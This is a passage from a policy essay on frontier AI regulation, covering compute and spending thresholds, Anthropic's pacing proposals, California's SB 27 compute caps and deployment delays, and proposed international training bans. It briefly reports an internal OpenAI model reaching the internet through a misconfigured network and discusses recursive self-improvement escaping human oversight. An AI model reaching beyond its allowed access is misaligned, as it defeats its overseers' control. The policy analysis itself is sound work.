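Most defenders of compute thresholds do not want compute to decide what a developer may do with a model. They want it to decide which models get tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from a publication on AI policy, sets out a two-stage system that works as follows:

1. The government sets a compute threshold somewhat above the best existing models, which testers already know to be safe in the relevant respects.
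2. Developers test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
3. Restrictions apply only to models that the tests show to be dangerous.
4. If a whole generation of models passes, the government raises the threshold.

The argument for screening models by size first is that it saves money on testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 1,000 models a year, a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model, and 20 models exceed the threshold. Testing all of them would cost $500 million, while testing only the 20 would cost $10 million. The savings would matter most to small companies. *Transformer* argues that dropping compute thresholds and measuring danger directly, as some critics want, would force startups to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no risk.

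Testing just 20 of the 1,000 models is worthwhile only if the dangerous ones are among them, because nobody tests the other 980. *Transformer* argues that the capabilities regulators fear most do not exist yet and should appear first in the models trained with the most computation. Arnold and Bernardo support the same pairing for similar reasons. They add that training computation is still linked to capability when models also use computation at run time, because at any fixed amount of run-time computation, the model with more training tends to do better.

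The design also deals with part of the incentive problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. A developer above the threshold has to run the tests whether or not it suspects anything, so it cannot avoid regulation by choosing not to test. It can still avoid the restrictions by testing carelessly, because a careless test may miss the capability that triggers them. The second stage therefore needs outside testers, or at least outsiders who can check the developer's work.

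No law in force works quite like this. The EU comes closest, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must evaluate it and can use evidence about its capabilities to argue that the extra duties should not apply. California also combines compute with capability thresholds, but lets each developer decide what to do when a model crosses them.

### What a compute threshold misses

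Cohere, a company that develops language models, criticized compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Its main argument is that compute predicts harm only indirectly. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, because better data, better architectures and later fine-tuning can all improve a model with little extra compute. Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, which depends on the developer's safety work and on where people use the model as well. Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook the harms AI was already causing, and that nobody had clearly defined how to count operations.

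Cohere's best evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But computation also depends on the amount of training data. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for the small model and 4 × 10^24 for the large one. The small model won with about a fifth of the computation, which still supports Cohere's argument, but less dramatically than the parameter counts suggest. The example shows that an efficient developer can overtake an inefficient one. It is weaker evidence on whether the very best models could come from below the threshold, because both models were well below 10^25.

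Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, which moved part of the computation from training to use.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many used considerably fewer, and the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. By late 2026, the threshold in all three state laws was too high to cover much of the frontier. This undercuts *Transformer*'s answer to the problem of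 missed models, which was that the frontier and the largest training runs were the same thing.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, saying that the 10^26 threshold can miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. This can happen because SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages reports about models below the threshold. A company can therefore be a "large frontier developer" because of one enormous model, yet have no duty to report incidents involving a nearly as capable model that falls below the threshold.

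The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chip counts and prices, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26, though the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more. Careful outside estimates had placed models on the wrong side of the legal threshold, and the error came to light because Anthropic chose to publish. Regulators who want to check how much compute a model used will need access to the developer's records.

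### Attaching duties to companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI to banking and insurance, where American law often supervises the firm as a whole because products change quickly and one bad process can make a safe product risky overnight.

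A spending trigger would have covered Anthropic's efficient models. The company would qualify on its total spending, and its duties could extend to all its models, whatever each one took to train. Regulators would not need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company's duties could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems or hundreds of small models working together. Spending is also a better measure than revenue, which the state laws use. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing can train a frontier model, but under SB 53 it would escape the framework requirement and all the civil penalties.

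Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This seems right, and SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together.

They acknowledge that they have no comparable answer for dangerous models from small companies. Efficiency gains make this a near-term problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models evaluated on different tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. If costs fall in proportion, a capability that requires a $100 million training run today will require one costing less than $3 million in two years. A company spending that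 much would be far below any threshold meant for the largest companies.

A spending trigger also doesn't settle when stricter safeguards should start. It identifies which companies to watch and puts them all under the same rules from the day they qualify. A law that demands more once a model can help someone build a weapon still needs a capability threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that one might be reasonable for clearly dangerous capabilities, but urge caution because experts disagree about how to recognise them. Spending seems the better way to decide who must test and report, but poorly suited to deciding what they must do about the results.

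### Keeping the number up to date

The usual reply is that governments should revise compute thresholds regularly. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but they acknowledge that companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and agencies may lack the expertise. They therefore recommend reviews on a fixed schedule, by a named body with enough staff, under a clause that limits how far the law can expand. For example, the clause could confine updates to the most advanced models and those that materially increase a stated risk.

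SB 53 has a schedule and a named body for updating its threshold, but the process is slow. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the Legislature acted on them that year, a new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, about 27 months after the governor signed the law. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at signing would take less than 2 × 10^24 by then. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. At the sixfold rate, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress.

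Legislators could instead write a yearly reduction into the law, but as with a fixed date, they would have to guess the pace of progress. If they assumed that efficiency would improve sixfold a year and it improved only threefold, the right threshold after 27 months would be almost five times as high as the scheduled one.

Regulators would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models for new dangers. The same threshold cannot also control a known danger, because it would have to fall as smaller training runs become able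 to produce that danger each year.

A law could set two size thresholds. The higher one would rise as frontier models grow and would trigger broad testing for new dangers. Models above a lower threshold, which would fall as algorithms improve, would need only a few cheap tests for known dangers such as weapons advice. Arnold and Bernardo's proposals for tiered requirements and exemptions would suit this system well, because a developer whose model had proved harmless after months of use could apply to leave the lower tier. Regulators would still have to handle hundreds of models, and each exemption would depend on someone's judgement of what the model can do.

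## The case for limits that apply now

No law in force makes an AI developer slow down. The size thresholds in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to report, and a capability trigger would not restrict development until a test gave a worrying result. Some researchers, company employees and legislators think waiting for that result is already too risky. Their proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to an international ban on large training runs.

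Many supporters of limits that apply now worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If this happened quickly, models could pass several dangerous thresholds between rounds of tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments also have to control who runs it, which takes more invasive measures than controlling who trains one.

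### From an open letter to a waiting period

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who would rather wait for a capability trigger could also sign it.

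Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in September. It argued that companies had to slow the growth in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
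2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test and audit the models.
3. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with roughly the access of an employee, check each company's safety practices from within.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
5. The frontier as a whole advances at a controlled pace.

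The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 90 days and the wait is 75 days. When its researchers are allowed to use a model, the next one is 15 days from completion. If AI speeds up research until a new model arrives every 30 days, two newer models exist when the wait ends. The rule therefore keeps researchers further behind the newest model as progress accelerates.

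Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each model that advances the frontier. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model behaves as its developers intend.

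These measures would probably gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait kept up throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimated effect of the six-week training delay is only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

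Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland views the offer more favorably, partly because the 14 days give the company practice.

### How California's SB 27 would bind a company

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors include California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a company spends on frontier research and delay the use of new models in that research. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative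 session begins in earnest on 4 January, so legislators would have less than three months to pass the bill before the limits are due to start.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they explain that the bill's limits apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. This is close to the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but it restricts research instead of requiring more paperwork.

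The bill doesn't yet give a percentage for the cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. The customers' share includes 2% of total compute that produces material the company later trains on, so 66% counts as capabilities work. If this company had a million chips, a 20% cap would cut the number used for capabilities work from 660,000 to 200,000. In the paper's example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 51%.

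Because the cap is a percentage, a company that buys more chips can use more of them for research. The company in the example would be back to 660,000 research chips once it owned 3.3 million chips. That would take log₂(3.3) ≈ 1.7 doublings, or about 21 months if its stock of chips doubles every year. Even then, it would have less than a third of the research chips it could have used without the cap. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, by about a year.

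The delay would run from the last change to a model's weights. During the delay, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves the length blank. If it were 60 days, a model finished on 1 June could be used for that research from 31 July. If engineers updated the model on 20 July, the new version would have to wait until 18 September, though they could presumably still use the unchanged June version. Amodei's version requires someone to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last, whereas SB 27 covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

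elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two limits, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay matters more in the long run. They also describe a freeze, under which companies could not use any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. A freeze is a capability threshold that restricts only one use of a model.

From July 2027, SB 27 would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of progress in other ways. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day, so a long violation could cost far more than under SB 53. A stricter bill introduced the same day, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary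 moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the lawmakers' package.

### Deciding which work counts

A company under a cap has an incentive to describe its capability research as something else, and much of that research is ambiguous. For example, training a model to stop inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any computation that makes AI more capable toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and running AI agents that help with any of these.

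In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress even when companies try to get around it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does would achieve this. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and on serving outside customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

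If the cap counts too much, safety research that also improves capabilities would have to compete with training runs for space under it. Westover and Sheffield would also mostly ignore work that uses little compute. This is practical, but such work can produce very valuable ideas, and the cap would do little to slow that progress.

To enforce a cap, Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job, with the chip-hours it used, its owner, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. AI systems and staff would classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. It would also describe around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a share f of that compute is really disguised capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample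 is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

This is about 96% if the share is a tenth but only 45% if it is a fiftieth. Someone also has to recognise the project from its description. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20% could be using 26%, 30% more than it is allowed.

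A delay needs the same records. Without them, a company could violate the delay on chips that nobody monitors, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

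### International caps and prohibition

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations on training, which only one international project could exceed. Developers above a second, lower threshold, which Miotti doesn't quantify, would have to show regulators that their systems were safe. Every few months, governments would also practise shutting systems down, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

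Miotti objects that company safety policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, even though nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for them. Bengio and colleagues' version of capability triggers partly meets this objection because it requires the developer to make the case for safety. But Miotti acknowledges that experts do not know how to show that a very advanced system is safe. If so, regulators who took the requirement seriously would have to refuse permission, and the lower threshold would also become a ban.

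Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, have drafted a full agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and these are its main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 operations | Needs approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, who monitor it |
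| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

The main limit is a hundredth of California's current threshold, low enough that even DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, exceeded it. A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

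The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 10^24 operations take five years. But 10^23 take only six months, so the limit protects the ban on new models much better than the ban on improving old ones.

Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary. They think inspectors could enforce it partly by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do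 such research.

### What would end the limits

Most of these proposals include conditions for easing their limits. Miotti's international project could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that this was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions when alignment research has a record of several years' success, experts agree that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments now build the means to halt AI development. Any later halt would last until the field had justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

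These proposals restrict development until someone finds evidence of safety, whereas a capability trigger lets it continue until someone finds evidence of danger. When the evidence is poor, a trigger risks letting a dangerous model through, and the proposed restrictions risk holding back a harmless one for years. Lifting the restrictions also depends on who decides. The draft agreement requires the United States and China to agree on any change of policy, so either country could keep the ban in place alone.

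The milder proposals are closer to ordinary triggers. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Pachocki's suggested limits are similarly conditional, and Kaplan explains that they would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. SB 27 instead starts on a fixed date and lets officials adjust its limits later.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they chose to limit computation instead because developers learn a model's abilities only after training it. Their draft keeps one capability trigger, which lets the technical body pause a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities.

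### Rivals, lost benefits and loopholes

The usual objection is that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they want an agreement. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show China it was serious, then resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

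A slower pace may be feasible even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal them, so weaker American models would slow China too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.

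That advantage shrinks if China pools its compute and American companies don't, a possibility Parrack considers. Suppose five American companies each hold a fifth of the US total. Each has 1.8 times China's entire supply and, under a 20% cap, may use 0.36 times that supply for research. A pooled Chinese project that spent 66% of its compute on research would have almost twice as much research compute as any one of them. The American companies would still have more in total, but they would duplicate much of each other's work.

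Slower progress also delays benefits such as new medicines. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of SB 27 can answer that companies could still sell their newest models immediately and would have more compute for customers. This objection is harder to answer for the draft agreement, which preserves today's AI but gives up most improvements. Its supporters accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would give the lost medicines much more weight.

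Companies could also evade SB 27's rules in several ways, according to Lifland and colleagues. A developer could do its research with models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the delay doesn't cover. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model just under that limit would match one trained six months earlier with about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It would not match the largest older models, so at that rate the loophole is serious only if the delay is long. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably already improving so fast that a delay of several months would make it serious. Startups could also do research with a large developer's newest models and pass the results back. Independent verification of the compute reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

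Competition law is a problem mainly for voluntary pacing. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel even when the aim is safety. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a commitment by one company, and Pachocki suggested that companies adopt limits individually. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Amodei regards even six weeks as a substantial sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law can slow all of them at once without requiring them to make a deal.

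## The case for existing law, transparency and voluntary agreements

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told the leading companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe, as Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

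This does little for a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too. But sceptics of new AI rules have stronger arguments, most of which don't depend on trusting the companies.

### Regulating uses instead of models

A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must still obey laws against lending discrimination, and a criminal who uses it to write scam emails is still committing fraud. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026), Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, therefore advises legislators to check first whether existing rules cover a concern, and to aim any new ones at specific applications. In another Cato article, *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), Frazier would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development.

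Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, develop the argument most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but to spread only as fast as organisations learn to use it. Before a company lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to prove reliable in less important work, where one that took its instructions too literally would fail. Financial controls, safety regulation and human supervision provide further protection. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every setting in which it will be used, so Narayanan and Kapoor see little sense in holding the developer responsible for the risks in each.

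They particularly criticise nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on releasing model weights. Many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. With fewer suppliers, a flaw in one model would also expose everyone who relied on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

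Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological weapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic biological materials and tracking access to dangerous ones. In the earlier calculation, regulators accepted one extra attack per thousand years. If such checks stopped nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, a model's help could be ten times as effective before the model crossed that threshold. The checks would work equally well against someone using a foreign model, a stolen one or a textbook.

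In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs stronger justification: it restricts activity because of harm that is expected but not yet seen, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

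By this standard, a capability trigger in a statute is less extraordinary than an emergency order, because a legislature has debated it and it restricts nothing until a model shows the dangerous ability. But it still puts the burden on developers instead of on the people who misuse their models.

Laws on how people use AI also leave a gap, because a model can cause trouble before any bank or hospital has it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model used a misconfigured network to reach the internet in September. The model's access was limited, but OpenAI suspended part of its training work while it improved security. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to govern AI through existing law in each sector. He still supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents with internal models,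 and independent testing inside the companies.

Liability is a weaker protection than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the cause of a harm is often uncertain, and Lorica asks how anyone would separate a flaw in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government creates new problems each time it relies on laws written for other industries. They compare this to software engineers patching a bad foundation until repairs take all their time. They want Congress to rebuild the legal foundation and create a new expert agency.

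Resilience is also hard to achieve, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, because it needs money, legislation and many agencies working together. The US government has done little of this so far. They also accept that limiting access to a new model may help in the short run, though the delay might last only a few months. If hospitals and power companies used those months to repair their systems, a capability trigger and a resilience programme would support each other.

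Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In September Narayanan added that people could lose control at "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with too few points for human oversight, and called it a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute or harm thresholds. This comes close to accepting a capability trigger for one capability. Lorica doubts that anyone has defined that capability well enough to regulate it, since it is unclear whether it includes, for example, a coding agent that improves a training pipeline.

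### Evidence before rules

In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and follow plans to prevent AI catastrophes. As the bill got closer to Governor Newsom's decision, academics, executives and politicians increasingly called for "evidence-based" policy. Transformer observed that many of them doubted AI could ever cause a catastrophe, but conceded that they were broadly right about the evidence at the time, since nobody had seen a model help an amateur design a biological weapon. Newsom vetoed the bill, but said that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

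Narayanan and Kapoor argue on principle for gathering evidence first. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, a speculative risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by factors of ten or more, and they aren't based on comparable past events or a precise model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

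But measuring an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas people may learn some things about advanced AI only by building it, and the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) adds that it would be wrong to dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as the work of charlatans, because many well-informed people take them seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records.

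Some of the scholars who wanted evidence-based policy called in a joint paper for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer pointed out that this closely resembled an if-then commitment. Someone who demands evidence can accept such a rule because it imposes no restrictions until the evidence arrives. Cato's Juan Londono warned the Trump administration against answering every advance in AI capability with panic and heavier regulation, and agreeing on a rule beforehand may help prevent that.

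Supporters of if-then commitments disagreed about enforcement. Some wanted companies to make the commitments voluntarily, some wanted the law to require companies to write and keep their own, and others wanted governments to write them. *Transformer* took the middle position, which is close to what California enacted a year later in SB 53. *Transformer* argued that experts knew too little to write specific thresholds into law, but that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises nobody enforced.

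*Transformer* also warned that if legislators waited until a model crossed a tripwire to act, passing a law might take another 24 months. By then, models would manage tasks about 11 times as long if time horizons double every seven months, or 64 times as long if they double every four.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work, because a measure that helps against one danger can worsen another. Limiting access to models might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies. Whether an if-then rule avoids this problem depends on the response it triggers. They would probably welcome a rule that funded better screening of orders for biological materials after a worrying result on a biology test, and oppose one that banned open release.

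The blueprint also requires people who want evidence to say in advance what would persuade them. For weapons advice, that could be a laboratory trial, like those Karnofsky proposed, in which amateurs did much better with a model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably also want to know how real attackers use AI, but they find very little research on this. *Transformer* suggests that if someone refuses to say what evidence would persuade them, it is fair to wonder whether they want evidence-based regulation or no regulation.

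### Who gains from the rules

Sacks describes proposals such as Amodei's as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can gain even from rules that cost them money, because the rules could leave them with fewer competitors. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales would spend 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million in sales would spend 10%.

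AI companies help to write the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In October, Sacks criticised a bill Anthropic had drafted that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning forecast that at least 103 models will exceed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, which gives his concern some support.

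A size threshold is the simplest remedy. According to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws (2026), most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $5 million cost would be less than 1% of a covered company's revenue. Anthropic's support for a 10^25 threshold also doesn't fit the charge well, since McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, which is odd if they would benefit all the large companies. The charge is a good reason to read a bill closely, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are useless, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

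Legislators could find out how much of the objection is about startups by adding a condition such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in yearly research spending, which would exempt nearly all startups. If Sacks is mainly worried about startups, that should change his mind about at least some of the bill.

### One national law or many state laws

In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal framework based on six principles, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws with a single set of rules.

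The best argument against leaving AI rules to individual states is that one large state's rules on training would in practice bind the whole country. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts AI with pork. Farmers across the country changed how they raised pigs because of a California law, but in theory they could have kept separate herds for California. Developers cannot divide up the training of a model in the same way. Another Lawfare article questioned whether California could hire enough experts on state salaries, or weigh the national security trade-offs without access to classified intelligence. Differing state rules would also add costs, which the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) compares to the tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine.

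So far the states have been fairly consistent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois share a compute threshold. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that states can test different ideas in parallel while Congress sets a minimum. Parallel testing works better for reporting rules than for training rules. If a developer changes its training to comply with one state's law, the model changes in every state, so nobody can compare the results.

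Overriding state laws also leaves a gap if Congress has nothing to replace them with. LawAI notes that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which failed to pass, offered no federal AI policy. It also thinks it is too early to decide which level of government should regulate what. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, is more hopeful about a federal law, because members of Congress who want strict rules will have to accept lighter ones to avoid a presidential veto.

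None of this counts against capability triggers, since a federal law could include them as easily as a state law. Evidence on compliance could settle much of the remaining disagreement. If developers can satisfy every state with one safety framework and one reporting procedure, Cato's complaint about cost is much weaker. If two states impose incompatible requirements on the same training run, defenders of state laws should accept that Congress needs to act.

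### Disclosure as the first step

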